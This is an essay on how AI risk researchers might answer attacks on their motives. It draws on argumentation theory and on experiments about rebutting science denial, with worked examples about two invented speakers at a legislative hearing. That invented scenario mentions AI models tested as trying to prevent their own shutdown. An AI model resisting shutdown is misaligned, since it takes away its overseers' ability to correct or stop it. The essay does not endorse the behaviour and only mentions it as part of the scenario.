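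This weakens the claim that warnings distract the public, though companies could still intend them to. Warnings could also distract politicians, funders or journalists without changing what ordinary readers worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, makes a similar distinction between individual readers and institutions. The critics usually have institutions in mind. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in The Tribune's *Anthropic, OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* that the renewed talk of existential risk was pushing aside dangers such as military AI, which already kills people.

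Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that a few headlines can raise concern about catastrophe when no critic is present. For anyone interested in motives, their main gap is that they didn't compare speakers. It is unknown whether the same headlines would work with a comment underneath about Anthropic's stock-market listing.

Longer arguments seem able to change people's views more, at least if they are willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. The study had no control group, and people who attend such an event on a weekday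 are not typical. Attendees may also have guessed what the organisers hoped to find.

### Experiments on the messenger

Only a few studies vary who gives the warning, and none includes a critic who questions that person's motives. The closest is an experiment from April 2026, described in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026). It showed 635 Chinese adults an imitation post from the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to scientists, AI companies, the government, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds, then rated its credibility and their own fear of AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

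The public description of the data covers this design but not which source people believed most. Even with that result, the experiment couldn't compare the three main kinds of AI risk researcher, because none of the six sources was a nonprofit. It also didn't measure support for regulation. If readers believed scientists more than companies, the reason could be their assumptions about profit or about expertise.

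*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read one of four passages, chosen at random. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner each wrote one, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Because each author made a different argument, the survey can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the argument. Testing the author's effect would require putting different names on the same passage.

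### How AI differs from foot powder and vaccines

AI is far more familiar to the public than the claim about foot powder was. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This familiarity should make attacks on motives less effective.

The Harvard event fits this. Among attendees who knew little about AI risk beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the danger and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 percent lowered it. If new arguments barely move people who know the subject, a remark about the speaker's salary probably won't either. But most of the 69 percent who had followed the news still have to rely on someone else's judgment of the danger, so what they know may only slightly weaken the effect of such remarks.

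Existing opinions should also reduce the average effect of these attacks. In Gierth and Bromme's experiments, the opinions people already held mattered far more than a hostile comment. About two-thirds of the people in the Politico poll already saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

However, many people may not hold their opinions about AI firmly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. If this means that people haven't thought the matter through, an accusation could change their minds more easily than it could change a parent's mind about vaccines. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers other reasons why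 talk of extinction hasn't mobilised people, including a wish to avoid thinking about death. In that case, people's belief may be quite firm even though they prefer to worry about something else.

In 2025, political ideology explained only 2 percent of the variation in how Americans rated AI scientists, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists in 2023. Fewer people will therefore reject an accusation because it comes from the other party, which should make attacks on AI researchers more effective than attacks on climate scientists. AI may become more partisan, however. Walter said in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet". President Trump has since called talk of a risk to humanity a "HOAX" to help China. Even so, 60 percent of his voters saw at least a moderate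 risk in September 2026, only ten points lower than among Kamala Harris's voters.

In the experiments on other sciences, the accusation came from one side, but in the dispute over AI both sides make accusations. Their effects on whether listeners believe AI is dangerous should partly cancel out, since a listener who distrusts both camps equally has no reason to move towards either. Their effects on trust in the people involved may instead add up. If Sacks and a left-wing critic of Silicon Valley, who agree on little else, both say that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest, a listener may take their agreement as confirmation.

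The biggest difference is that many people who warn about AI also build it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says that when a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions on faster development, critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. This makes AI companies' employees easier to attack than Dr Martinez was. But money is a less simple explanation for their warnings than it was for his praise of the powder, and about half of the public already thinks that AI leaders believe what they say. No poll shows whether these two points outweigh the suspicion caused by building AI while warning about it.

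For researchers at universities and nonprofits, the direction of the effect depends on whether the audience associates them with AI companies. A critic has less to cite against a professor without shares in an AI company than against Dr Martinez, who had a consultancy, so the effect should be smaller. Nonprofits are more exposed because, as Olson notes, many safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and accept free use of AI models. A critic who mentions these ties can transfer some of the public's dislike of AI companies to people who don't work for one.

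AI risk researchers at universities and nonprofits may also have more trust to lose than AI executives do. Nearly half of Americans already have no trust at all in AI companies' leaders, so an accusation can't lower their trust. No comparable survey has measured trust in these researchers. If people see them mainly as scientists, they start out much more trusted than executives, and the same accusation could harm them more than it harms Amodei.

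## What replies do argumentation theorists recommend?

Argumentation theorists generally advise a researcher to answer questions about her motives if she has asked people to take her word for something. If she hasn't, they advise her to say briefly that her argument doesn't depend on trusting her, and then return to the argument. They disagree about what she should do if the critic persists, especially about whether she should tell him he has committed a fallacy.

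Two invented speakers can show how the advice works. Ruth is the researcher at the nonprofit institute whose tests found that leading AI models tried to prevent their own shutdown in one run out of twenty. Daniel works for a large AI company and owns shares in it. He says his company's next model, still unreleased, did the same in one run out of ten. At a public hearing, both support a bill that would require AI developers to run such tests before every release and publish the results. The bill exempts companies with annual revenue below $100 million. Ruth's transcripts are online, but Daniel's company keeps its transcripts secret.

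A critic tells both Ruth and Daniel that the bill is regulatory capture. He says that Ruth's donors have invested in the biggest AI companies, and that Daniel's company can easily afford the tests while its rivals can't.

No single theorist covers everything Ruth and Daniel have to consider, but the various recommendations fit together as a series of decisions.

| Decision | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
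| Is the remark worth answering? | Go on | Ignore it |
| Does it contain an objection to the proposal? | Answer that objection | Go on |
| Did the speaker ask people to rely on their word? | Disclose the interest and point to sources that don't share it | Say so in a sentence and return to the premises |
| Does the critic keep talking about motives? | Ask which premise the motive affects | Drop the subject |
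| Does the critic say that no answer could count? | Object to that in plain words | Don't accuse him of anything |

### Whether to answer at all

Some attacks need no reply. In *How should one respond to fallacious moves?*, van Eemeren says a fallacious remark may not matter much if the speaker didn't fully realise what he was saying. The other person can correct it at once or just ignore it.

Ignoring a deliberate attack is riskier. Innocenti (2011), in *Countering Questionable Tactics by Crying Foul*, thinks ignoring it can work if the audience will notice for itself that only one speaker is sticking to the argument. But silence gives the attacker no reason to stop, and he can later deny doing anything questionable. The audience may also think that the target missed the attack or doesn't care whether the debate is fair.

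Silence would be a mistake at the hearing, because legislators would assume Ruth and Daniel had no answer to a specific charge about the bill. On social media, where hundreds of strangers may repeat the same accusation, Ruth could reasonably answer it once on her institute's website and ignore the repetitions.

### The objection inside the accusation

*The Ways Of Criticism* (Krabbe and Van Laar, 2010) distinguishes objections to a point of view, to an argument or part of one, to the person arguing, and to the circumstances in which that person argues. The charge of "regulatory capture" combines at least two of these. It implies that the bill would hurt smaller companies, an objection to the bill, and that Ruth and Daniel support it for that reason, an objection to them.

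The objection to the bill would matter even if Ruth and Daniel had no selfish motives, since a law that ruined small developers might well be a bad law. So they should say which companies the bill covers and what the tests would cost. Amodei did much the same when he pointed to the revenue exemption in California's law. Anyone can check this kind of answer, but the speaker then has to respond to the result. If the tests would bankrupt a company with revenue of $150 million, Ruth and Daniel have to change the bill or argue that its benefits justify that harm.

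They also need to notice what the critic's question assumes. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, gives the example of a member of parliament who asks why his constituents are suffering "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The reply is that the government is doing its best to retrain employees and to proceed humanely. This may be true, but it leaves the words "savage and unacceptable" unchallenged, which makes the government look guilty. Similarly, if the critic asks Daniel, "Why are you frightening people to shut out your rivals?" and Daniel answers that his company has always supported startups, he seems to accept that he is frightening people and that the bill would shut somebody out. He should dispute both claims first.

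### When the argument doesn't depend on trust

After dealing with the bill, Ruth has to decide what to say about her donors. Garssen's theory allows the critic to test her impartiality if she has presented herself as an authority. She hasn't, since she has relied on transcripts anyone can read. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, says that the point of giving an argument is that other people don't have to take the speaker's word.

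Walton borrows a warning from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately against defending oneself too eagerly. Whately advised challenging the accuser to prove the charge. He compared an overeager defender to an army that could easily hold its fort but marches out to fight in the open and loses, and he quoted the French proverb *Qui s'excuse, s'accuse* ("whoever excuses himself accuses himself"). Ruth is in a strong position as long as she relies on the transcripts. She would give up that advantage by trying to prove that she is sincere, since nobody can prove that they have no hidden motive.

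A critic who says that money changed Ruth's results has to produce some sign of it. It isn't enough to answer that she must be biased if she can't prove she is unbiased. Another of Walton's examples shows why. A customer who has lost her receipt claims that a dry cleaner lost her dress, and the cleaner's books contain no record of it. The judge rules against her because she had to show that she had handed the dress over. She can't win by arguing that the cleaner has failed to prove he never received it.

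But Ruth shouldn't treat every question about money as an accusation. She can say who funds her institute in one sentence, and refusing would look worse than anything on the list. Aikin also accepts that listeners may have to trust a speaker to present all the relevant evidence, and Ruth chose which models to test and which runs to count. If the critic asks about those choices, she should explain how she made them, because "you don't have to trust me" isn't an adequate answer.

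Defending her character instead would be a tactical mistake for Ruth. Her donors have little bearing on her evidence, but if she asks people to believe her because she is honest, the critic may fairly ask what might make her less honest. She could also break a rule of relevance, which Garssen says speakers do when they boast of good deeds or many friends that have nothing to do with the standpoint.

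### When it does

Daniel can't tell people to check the transcripts, because his company won't release them. He is asking the people at the hearing to take his word, so the question about his interests is legitimate and he has to answer it.

Krabbe and Walton suggest how he could do so in their discussion of Wilma, the coal company director who joins a debate about acid rain. If she argues that the problem isn't serious, she might concede that people would expect someone in her position to say so, then add that a recent investigation by an independent agency reached the same conclusion. If she argues that it is serious, she might concede that her company contributes to it but say that she and the rest of the board are trying to do something about it.

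Daniel would do well to follow the first suggestion, which matches Aikin's advice to listeners to look for other sources before accepting a claim from someone with a conflict of interest. Daniel can save them the trouble by naming a source, but it has to be one that doesn't share the interest in question. Ruth's tests found the same behaviour in other models, but if her donors have invested in Daniel's company, the critic will say her support proves his point. A government testing institute would be better, and a team known for thinking people exaggerate the dangers of AI would be better still.

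The second suggestion is weaker, because nearly every company accused of causing harm says it is working on the problem. Daniel would need to point to something that cost his company money, such as a delay to the new model's release.

Daniel should also disclose his shares, preferably before anyone asks. Disclosure may tell the critic something he didn't know and may lead listeners to discount Daniel's evidence more than they should, but concealment is usually worse. When Krabbe and Walton describe the criticism of Wilma as a powerful attack on her sincerity, they assume that she hadn't told the others about her seat on the board. If Daniel has already mentioned his shares, the critic can still call them a reason for doubt but can't say that Daniel hid them.

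However, disclosure alone doesn't answer the question about bias. It only tells people they have a reason to be careful. If a speaker discloses that he owns shares and then carries on as if that settled the matter, his listeners know what might bias him but still can't tell whether it does.

### A poor and a better reply for each speaker

| Speaker | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | "I've given fifteen years to this subject for half of what a company would pay me. I resent the suggestion that anyone could buy me." | "Two of our donors have invested in AI companies, and the full list is on our website. But you don't have to trust us, because you can read the transcripts and run the tests yourself. The bill exempts companies with revenue below $100 million. If it would still hurt small firms, please tell us how." |
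| Daniel | "That's an ad hominem. Facts are facts, whoever I work for." | "I own shares in my company, and it has lobbied for this bill. It already runs these tests and some of its rivals don't, so it might gain from the law. Please don't rely on me. The government's testing institute has our full results, and you can ask it whether I've described them fairly. You can also ask it what the tests would cost a company just above the exemption." |

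Ruth's poor reply may be completely true, and some listeners would sympathise, but it moves the discussion from the transcripts to her salary. In her better reply, she answers the question about funding, explains why the answer matters little, and ends with a question about the bill.

Daniel's poor reply would have been nearly right for Ruth, but it is wrong for him because nobody else at the hearing can see the facts he is talking about. In his better reply, he admits that the bill might help his company, which the critic would have said anyway, and gives listeners a way to check the results and the cost.

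If no outsider has seen the results, Daniel should claim less. He could say, "I can't show you these results, so treat them as a reason to send inspectors and not as proof." If inspectors then looked hard for signs that he had exaggerated and found none, people could tentatively conclude that he hadn't. Walton reasons similarly in another example. When a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy, Walton thinks it reasonable to conclude, tentatively, that Bob isn't one. But this reasoning depends on a thorough search, so the inspection would prove little if the company chose which files to hand over.

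### Why the company employee owes more

Daniel owes a fuller answer mainly because his claim rests on his word and only his company holds the records that could confirm it. He also has a larger and more direct interest, since his shares may rise if the law hurts his company's rivals. Ruth owns no shares, so the critic has to argue that her donors want the same gain and that she is doing what they want. Daniel's company has also lobbied for the bill, so the charge of capture partly concerns what his employer has done, while in Ruth's case it is mostly a guess about her donors.

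None of this shows that Daniel is wrong or dishonest, and he, like Wilma, must have a chance to meet the burden. If he has disclosed his shares, named an independent source and explained what the bill would do to small firms, he has met it as well as anyone could. The critic then has to find fault with one of those answers rather than mention the shares again.

Daniel is also more exposed to another kind of attack, which Krabbe and Walton call situationally disqualifying. In their main example, a retired Dutch general says in December 1990 that the Netherlands should send ground forces to the Gulf, and his grandson answers, "It's all very well for you to talk, grandpa!", since the general won't have to go. The grandson means that someone who won't suffer from a policy has no business recommending it, which is different from accusing him of bias. A startup founder could attack Daniel in the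 same way, by saying that it is easy to demand expensive tests when you work at one of the richest companies in the world.

Krabbe and Walton reject such attacks in any discussion meant to settle a disagreement on its merits, because the attacks tend to end the discussion. Krabbe and Walton think the general might just grin at his grandson and carry on discussing the ground forces. They also cite the political theorist Steven Lukes on Margaret Thatcher, who in 1986 attacked people with good salaries and secure pensions for supporting sanctions that would put black South Africans out of work. Lukes objected that a rule like hers would stop most people from taking a moral stand on many issues. He also pointed out that many of the South Africans who would have suffered from sanctions supported them.

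That last point suggests a good reply for Daniel. He could name small AI companies that support the bill even though they would have to pay for the tests. If he can't find any, the founder's remark was unfair to him but has still drawn attention to a weakness in the bill.

### Asking the critic to be specific

If the critic brings up Ruth's donors again after she has answered him, she can ask whether they affected the transcripts, the choice of models, or the way she counted. Macagno supports this kind of request in a commentary on Jan Albert van Laar's paper *Criticism in need of clarification*. He writes that people who criticise a position imply that they have a reason for not accepting it and can state and defend that reason. Innocenti cites a milder version from Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs, who suggest replying that nobody has given any reason to think the doubts are well founded.

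This is probably the most useful reply for a speaker with good evidence, because only a serious critic can answer it. He might say, "You tested ten models and reported only four." She must then address that objection, and the discussion returns to the tests. If he says only that everyone knows who pays her, the audience can see that he has nothing to add.

The risk is that the critic has a better answer than the researcher expects. If she did leave out six models, she shouldn't ask the question in public. Even if she left out nothing, asking gives him another chance to repeat the charge more vividly.

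Daniel can use the same reply only after he has given listeners some way to check his claim. If he asks, "Which of my results do you think my shares have changed?", the critic can truthfully answer, "I haven't been allowed to see any of them."

### Whether to name the fallacy

Theorists disagree most about whether to say "that's an ad hominem". Walton holds that people who accuse someone of a fallacy must back the accusation with evidence. For an attack on motives, that means showing that the argument didn't rest on the speaker's credibility, or that the critic dismissed the argument altogether when he was entitled only to give it less weight. Ruth could show this at the hearing, but it would take her several minutes.

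Van Eemeren and his co-author Peter Houtlosser warn against automatically citing the rules, which they call a "goody two-shoes response" in a phrase Innocenti quotes. They worry that it starts a second discussion about procedure, which distracts people from the subject and tries their patience. They would have Ruth explain exactly where the critic's remark went wrong and invite him to repair it. She might say, "It's fair to ask who funds us, but you've gone from our funding to the conclusion that the tests are worthless. What's wrong with the tests?" This treats him as someone worth arguing with and lets him rejoin the discussion.

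Innocenti doubts that it will work on a critic who attacked on purpose. Such a critic doesn't want to repair a remark that is helping him, so she looks for ways to put pressure on him. Her evidence comes from Virginia's 1788 convention, which debated for three weeks whether to ratify the United States Constitution. The delegates constantly complained about one another's tactics, which Innocenti calls crying foul, but they didn't lecture one another on the rules of argument. One delegate, for example, asked, "Are we to be terrified into a belief of its necessity"?

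In her account, the complaint makes clear which standard the opponent has broken, so he can't say that he didn't know it. It also shows that breaking the standard damages the debate, and because the speaker keeps taking part, it gives the opponent a chance to behave better. An unfair complaint would make the speaker look bad, so the audience has some reason to think that she means it.

Suppose the critic tells the hearing that nobody in the AI safety movement can be trusted on anything. Ruth could cry foul by saying, "You're telling these legislators not to listen to anyone who has studied the question. They can judge evidence for themselves. Show them a test that we got wrong, and I'll answer you." The legislators could follow this without having heard of ad hominem arguments.

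Innocenti notes that the clashes in Virginia were fiercest in the first week and a half, and she thinks the complaints may help to explain why the delegates argued better afterwards. One convention can't show that the complaints helped, because the delegates might have calmed down anyway. The idea that an audience will take the speaker's risk as a sign of good faith also seems doubtful when everyone complains constantly. By Innocenti's account, Patrick Henry almost certainly used questionable tactics more than any other delegate, yet he complained that his opponents were trying to frighten spectators with "imaginary dangers".

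Henry's complaint closely resembles Sacks's charge that Anthropic was fear-mongering. Critics of AI risk researchers can therefore also complain of unfair tactics, and may sincerely believe they are defending the public against panic. A researcher who responds to "fear-mongering" with "ad hominem" only answers one complaint with another. She would do better to give her grounds for fear, because the charge of fear-mongering is unfair only if she has some.

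Other theorists give reasons to avoid the word "fallacy" entirely. Hitchcock doesn't think an ad hominem fallacy exists, so on his view anyone who names it is mistaken. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, Aberdein describes two errors that people make when they look for fallacies. They may see one where there is none, or assume that the conclusion of a fallacious argument must be false. Daniel makes the first error in his poor reply when he calls a fair question about his testimony an ad hominem. Ruth would make the second if she decided that the bill couldn't help big companies because the critic gave a bad argument that it would.

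Aikin agrees that people should discourage personal attacks, but he thinks complaining about them has a harmful side effect. People who notice such attacks tend to infer that their opponents have no better arguments, and may then conclude that their own case must be strong. He quotes both American conservatives and Barack Obama drawing such conclusions about their opponents. But partisans, like sports fans, notice the other side's fouls more readily than their own, and hostile comments can strengthen their existing views. They may therefore grow more confident without having learned anything about the subject.

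AI risk researchers should take this seriously. Sacks didn't address Clark's reasons for fear, but others might be able to. Mitchell and others doubt the danger for reasons unrelated to anyone's shares. A researcher who spends her time collecting examples of unfair attacks may stop looking for the best objections.

On balance, the theorists give Ruth more reason to explain what is wrong with a remark than to label it. A label is shorter and might work in a university seminar where everyone knows the term, but at a hearing it sounds pedantic, and a critic who asked a fair question will have good reason to resent it. She should save strong complaints for critics who say that no answer she gives could count. Krabbe and Walton consider that move wrong in any critical discussion, so she is unlikely to be mistaken in objecting to it.

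### Accusing the critic in return

If the critic at the hearing is a venture capitalist with money in AI startups, Ruth and Daniel will want to point that out. Doing so would be a tu quoque, because it answers one attack on motives with another.

Krabbe and Walton consider such an answer reasonable in principle and sometimes very effective, but they warn that it often marks the point where a discussion becomes a quarrel. They are also more tolerant of personal attacks in a televised debate, where the speakers want to impress an audience, than in a discussion meant to resolve a disagreement. Aikin is stricter and advises people to avoid even relevant personal attacks whenever they can make their case another way. He expects people to overrate the relevance of attacks on those they disagree with. In *Personal attack in argumentation*, Walton (2008) calls this kind of argument "inherently dangerous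 and emotional", though he accepts that questions about motives are sometimes relevant.

Walton discusses an old example of what usually goes wrong. A critic calls a hunter barbaric for killing hares and trout, and the hunter asks him why he eats the flesh of harmless cattle. The question is clever because it pushes the critic to defend eating meat. Walton advises him not to, since the hunter hasn't shown that eating meat is the same as hunting for sport. Even if the two were equally bad, that wouldn't make hunting any better. Similarly, the investor's shares are not evidence that Ruth counted her runs correctly.

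The accusation is legitimate in two situations. One is when the critic asks people to rely on his own judgment, for instance by saying he has invested in AI for twenty years and sees no danger. His interests are then as open to question as Daniel's. The other is when his attack depends on a general rule that would also disqualify him. Lukes argued this way against Thatcher, objecting that she didn't apply her principle about comfortable people to other cases. Daniel might say, "If nobody with money in AI may speak about this bill, neither of us can. I'd rather we both stayed and talked about the tests."

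Someone who replies this way is only asking the critic to apply his rule to everyone or give it up, not calling him corrupt or claiming that his interests excuse Daniel's. Krabbe and Walton regard holding people to what they have already granted in the same discussion as an impeccable way of arguing, even when it doesn't prove the speaker's own view.

Even a legitimate counter-accusation hurts Ruth more than it hurts Daniel. If it succeeds, the audience distrusts both sides and has to look elsewhere for evidence. Daniel loses little, since listeners already had good reason not to rely on his word. Ruth wanted them to read her transcripts, and they are less likely to do so if the hearing turns into an argument about who is paying whom.

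### Correct replies that keep people thinking about the accusation

One objection to all of this advice is that a correct reply can still be bad publicity. If Daniel talks about his shares for two minutes of a three-minute speech, viewers may remember the shares and forget the model. Whately makes much the same point with his proverb, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser have a closely related worry about discussions of procedure.

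Aikin observes that insulting people rarely changes their minds, but insulting them in front of others can change what the others think. It also warns listeners who are inclined to agree with the target that they can expect the same treatment. The critic at the hearing is speaking to the legislators. He doesn't expect Ruth to admit that her donors control her, and he may be happy for her to spend her time talking about them. She should therefore address her reply to the legislators too, and not wait for him to be satisfied.

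Ruth and Daniel can reduce the problem without dodging the question. Ruth can answer in one sentence and put the details online. She can also answer without repeating the charge, for example by saying "the bill exempts small companies" instead of "I'm not trying to capture the regulator", which is likely to remind people of it. If she finishes with the evidence, the critic has to change the subject to talk about her again. Daniel can mention his shares at the start of his speech, when they are background rather than a reply to an accusation.

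A reply that still keeps attention on the accusation is much worse for Ruth than for Daniel. Her transcripts are equally good whoever funds her, so time spent on her donors teaches the legislators nothing about AI. Daniel's listeners need to remember his shares until someone independent confirms his results. A reply that made them forget the shares would help his company but leave them trusting him more than they should.

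## Which replies work on audiences?

A calm reply about the subject usually persuades an audience better than silence, and it loses the speaker less respect than an angry one. Admitting a mistake also seems safe. There is much less evidence about the other replies that theorists recommend, such as disclosing a financial interest or naming an independent source.

None of the experiments is about AI, and in most of them the critic attacks a scientific finding rather than anyone's motives. *Counteracting climate denial*, a systematic review, notes that comparatively few studies have systematically tested whether countermeasures work. The critics in these experiments also usually reject something well established, such as the safety of an approved vaccine. AI risk researchers' claims are less widely accepted, and some of their critics are right about some things. Ruth and Daniel, the two invented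 speakers at the hearing, can therefore use the results to choose between replies, but not to predict how much a good one would achieve.

### Replying or staying silent

*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 American adults. Participants gave their opinion of genetically modified food or a vaccine against an invented disease, then read an exchange on an invented social network in which one user spread misinformation. In some versions, another user explained what was misleading about it and added some facts. Participants then gave their opinion again.

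People who saw a calm reply ended up with a better opinion of the vaccine or the food than people who saw no reply (d = 0.53). They were also more willing to get vaccinated or buy the food (d = 0.42). Neither figure measures trust in the person replying. Six earlier experiments, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States, had shown similar effects from having someone present to answer (0.49 for attitudes and 0.57 for intentions).

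The average correction of scientific misinformation may have a somewhat smaller effect. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, which other researchers often cited as evidence that corrections hardly work. The reply estimates the average effect of a correction at d = 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). That is a useful effect, but only about a third of the size an earlier meta-analysis found (1.14 to 1.33).

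These figures are about the same size as the harm that Barnes and colleagues measured when readers learned of a conflict of interest, but they don't show that a good reply would repair most of that harm. When a critic correctly says that Ruth's donors have invested in AI companies, she can't refute him as she could refute a false claim that a vaccine is dangerous. She can only show that the investments matter less than he thinks, and none of these experiments tested a reply of that kind.

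The experiments also didn't test whether replying spreads an accusation, because everyone in them had already seen the misinformation. On social media, a reply can bring an accusation to thousands of people who would have missed it. The results support answering the critic at the hearing, where all the legislators have heard him, but they don't show that Ruth should answer every stranger online.

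Researchers in this field usually measure how replies affect bystanders. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes three experiments with mock television debates about vaccination, and explains that committed deniers were not the intended audience because they are unlikely to change their minds. The theorists' advice to speak to the legislators rather than to the critic rests on the same assumption.

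### Facts or a personal counter-attack

*Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to testing an attack on motives. It divided 470 adults from a German-language online panel into five groups. Four watched four minutes of a real YouTube video in which an influencer says that science is built on lies, and the fifth watched a video about polishing shoes. The influencer claims that the authorities accepted the far-fetched ideas of Robert Koch and Louis Pasteur to frighten people, make money and stay in power. Sacks's charge of fear-mongering is milder but has the same structure.

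Three of the groups that saw the influencer then read eight comments, four praising him and four opposing him. For one group, the opposing comments insulted him, for example by mentioning his "lack of education". For another, they gave facts, for example that we can treat tuberculosis and cholera because Koch found their causes. The third group saw two opposing comments of each kind.

| Video and opposing comments | Trust in scientists (1 to 5) | How informative the comments were (1 to 5) | How trustworthy the comments were (1 to 5) |
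|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe care, no comments | 3.57 | | |
| Influencer, no comments | 3.78 | | |
| Influencer, personal attacks | 3.78 | 2.40 | 2.78 |
| Influencer, facts | 3.85 | 2.85 | 3.28 |
| Influencer, two of each | 3.81 | 2.80 | 3.30 |

Participants found the factual comments more informative and trustworthy than the insults. Till and colleagues report a d of about 0.15 for each difference, but dividing the differences by the standard deviations of the ratings gives nearly 0.4. Every other outcome was about the same whichever comments people had read: trust in scientists, belief in the value of science, support for research funding, belief in conspiracies and opinions of the influencer.

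The video hadn't reduced trust in scientists, so this result doesn't show that facts and insults are equally useless at restoring it. Till and colleagues found that the four groups that saw the influencer, taken together, trusted scientists slightly more than the people who watched the shoe video. Most participants already liked science. They rated their interest in it at 80 out of 100 on average, and half had a degree. An audience that already suspected scientists of being after money might have reacted differently to the video and to the comments.

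The four admiring comments may also have weakened the effect of the opposing ones. Even the group that read facts rated the comments only 49 on a scale from 0 (personally offensive) to 100 (factual). But readers trusted the mixed comments as much as the purely factual ones. So if Ruth answers with facts and two of her admirers insult the critic, the insults may not spoil her answer.

Till and colleagues also cite a study of conspiracy theories about COVID-19 that compared debunking the theories with discrediting their source. A lecture that explained and debunked the theories made people's political views less radical. Attacking the source's credibility only stopped those views from becoming more radical.

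Ruth might still want to mention that the critic has money in AI startups. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants judged a scientist whose claim was disputed by a critic. They trusted the scientist a little more if the critic had a conflict of interest (d = 0.15), and the effect was larger if the critic's expertise was in an unrelated field (d = 0.39). Only participants who knew a fair amount about science responded to either fact.

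The larger effect of expertise is surprising, since a reputation for sloppiness or a poor education hardly mattered in the foot powder experiment. Expertise may matter more in someone who disputes a claim, because readers want to know whether to take the objection seriously. In a dispute about AI, this would help Ruth against an investor but not against a professor such as Melanie Mitchell, the kind of critic most worth answering.

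The experimenters supplied the information in that experiment, so the scientist didn't have to make the accusation. If Ruth makes it herself, she is attacking someone, and De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald found that audiences have much less trust in people who attack others. A gain of 0.15 is unlikely to be worth that loss of trust. The evidence therefore favours Aikin's advice against counter-accusations over Krabbe and Walton's more tolerant view.

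### Staying calm

Schmid and Werner also tested angry replies defending science. These made the same arguments as the calm replies but added swear words, insults and capital letters. The figures are Cohen's d values, averaged across the experiments.

| Comparison | Opinion of the vaccine or food | Willingness to use it | Perceived competence of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm reply, compared with none | +0.53 | +0.42 | |
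| Angry reply, compared with none | +0.39 | +0.34 | |
| Angry reply, compared with a calm one | −0.13 | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.80 |

An angry reply persuaded people nearly as well as a calm one and clearly better than no reply, but it seemed far less competent. Anger didn't help the person spreading misinformation either, since it lowered the perceived competence of his comments even more (d = −0.95).

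Schmid and Werner found no sign that readers forgave an angry reply if the other user had been abusive first, or that they were impressed by a calm reply to abuse. The researchers had expected both. They suggest that people may expect hostility on social media, and that a doctor or an official spokesperson who swore might surprise readers more than the ordinary users in these experiments did.

Aggressive language did more harm in an experiment reported in König and Jucks's *Hot topics in science communication* (2019). In a debate about health research, a speaker either referred to "a series of methodological mistakes" or called the mistakes "really dumb". Participants thought the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible. This is compatible with Schmid and Werner's result, because someone may disapprove of an angry argument and still be influenced by it. König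 and Jucks asked people to judge the information, while Schmid and Werner compared people's opinions before and after reading.

How much the loss of respect matters depends on what the speaker needs from the audience. An anonymous user who corrects a single false claim has no reputation to protect. Ruth will want the legislators to listen to her again next year. Daniel has the most to lose, because the audience has to take his word for his claim.

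Too much enthusiasm can also backfire. König and Jucks (2020), in *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, found that advice on an online health forum seemed less trustworthy and less credible when it was full of positive adjectives than when it was worded neutrally. Whether the adviser worked for a university or a lobbying organisation made no significant difference. A researcher who answers doubts about her motives by calling her team "outstanding" and "deeply committed" will probably seem less trustworthy too.

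Ruth would probably do better with a plain sentence about the transcripts than with an analogy, such as saying that nobody accuses firefighters of wanting fires. A critic could respond that some firefighters have been arsonists. There is also some evidence that audiences prefer literal explanations. In *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, Little and Sulik (2025) collected replies to the question of why there are still monkeys if humans evolved from them, then showed a selection to Americans who accepted or denied evolution. Both groups rated literal explanations of the mistake as easier to understand, more effective and more persuasive than analogies. These were opinions about the replies, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind about evolution.

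### Exposing the tactic

Argumentation theorists disagree about whether Ruth should tell the critic that he has committed a fallacy. Researchers who study science denial have tested a similar reply, which they call technique rebuttal. It means explaining the trick that makes a bad argument look good, while topic rebuttal means giving the facts.

The six earlier experiments compared explaining an opponent's rhetorical technique with giving the facts. In one dialogue, Mr Miller says that nobody should have to take a vaccine until it is 100 percent safe. Mr Smith answers that scientists call this an "impossible expectation", since no treatment is completely safe, not even aspirin. He can also give the facts by describing how official laboratories check every batch. Explaining the technique improved people's attitudes towards vaccination or climate action by 0.31 standard deviations compared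 with not explaining it, and giving the facts improved them by 0.21. For intentions, the figures were 0.31 and 0.33 respectively. Using both was not reliably better than using one.

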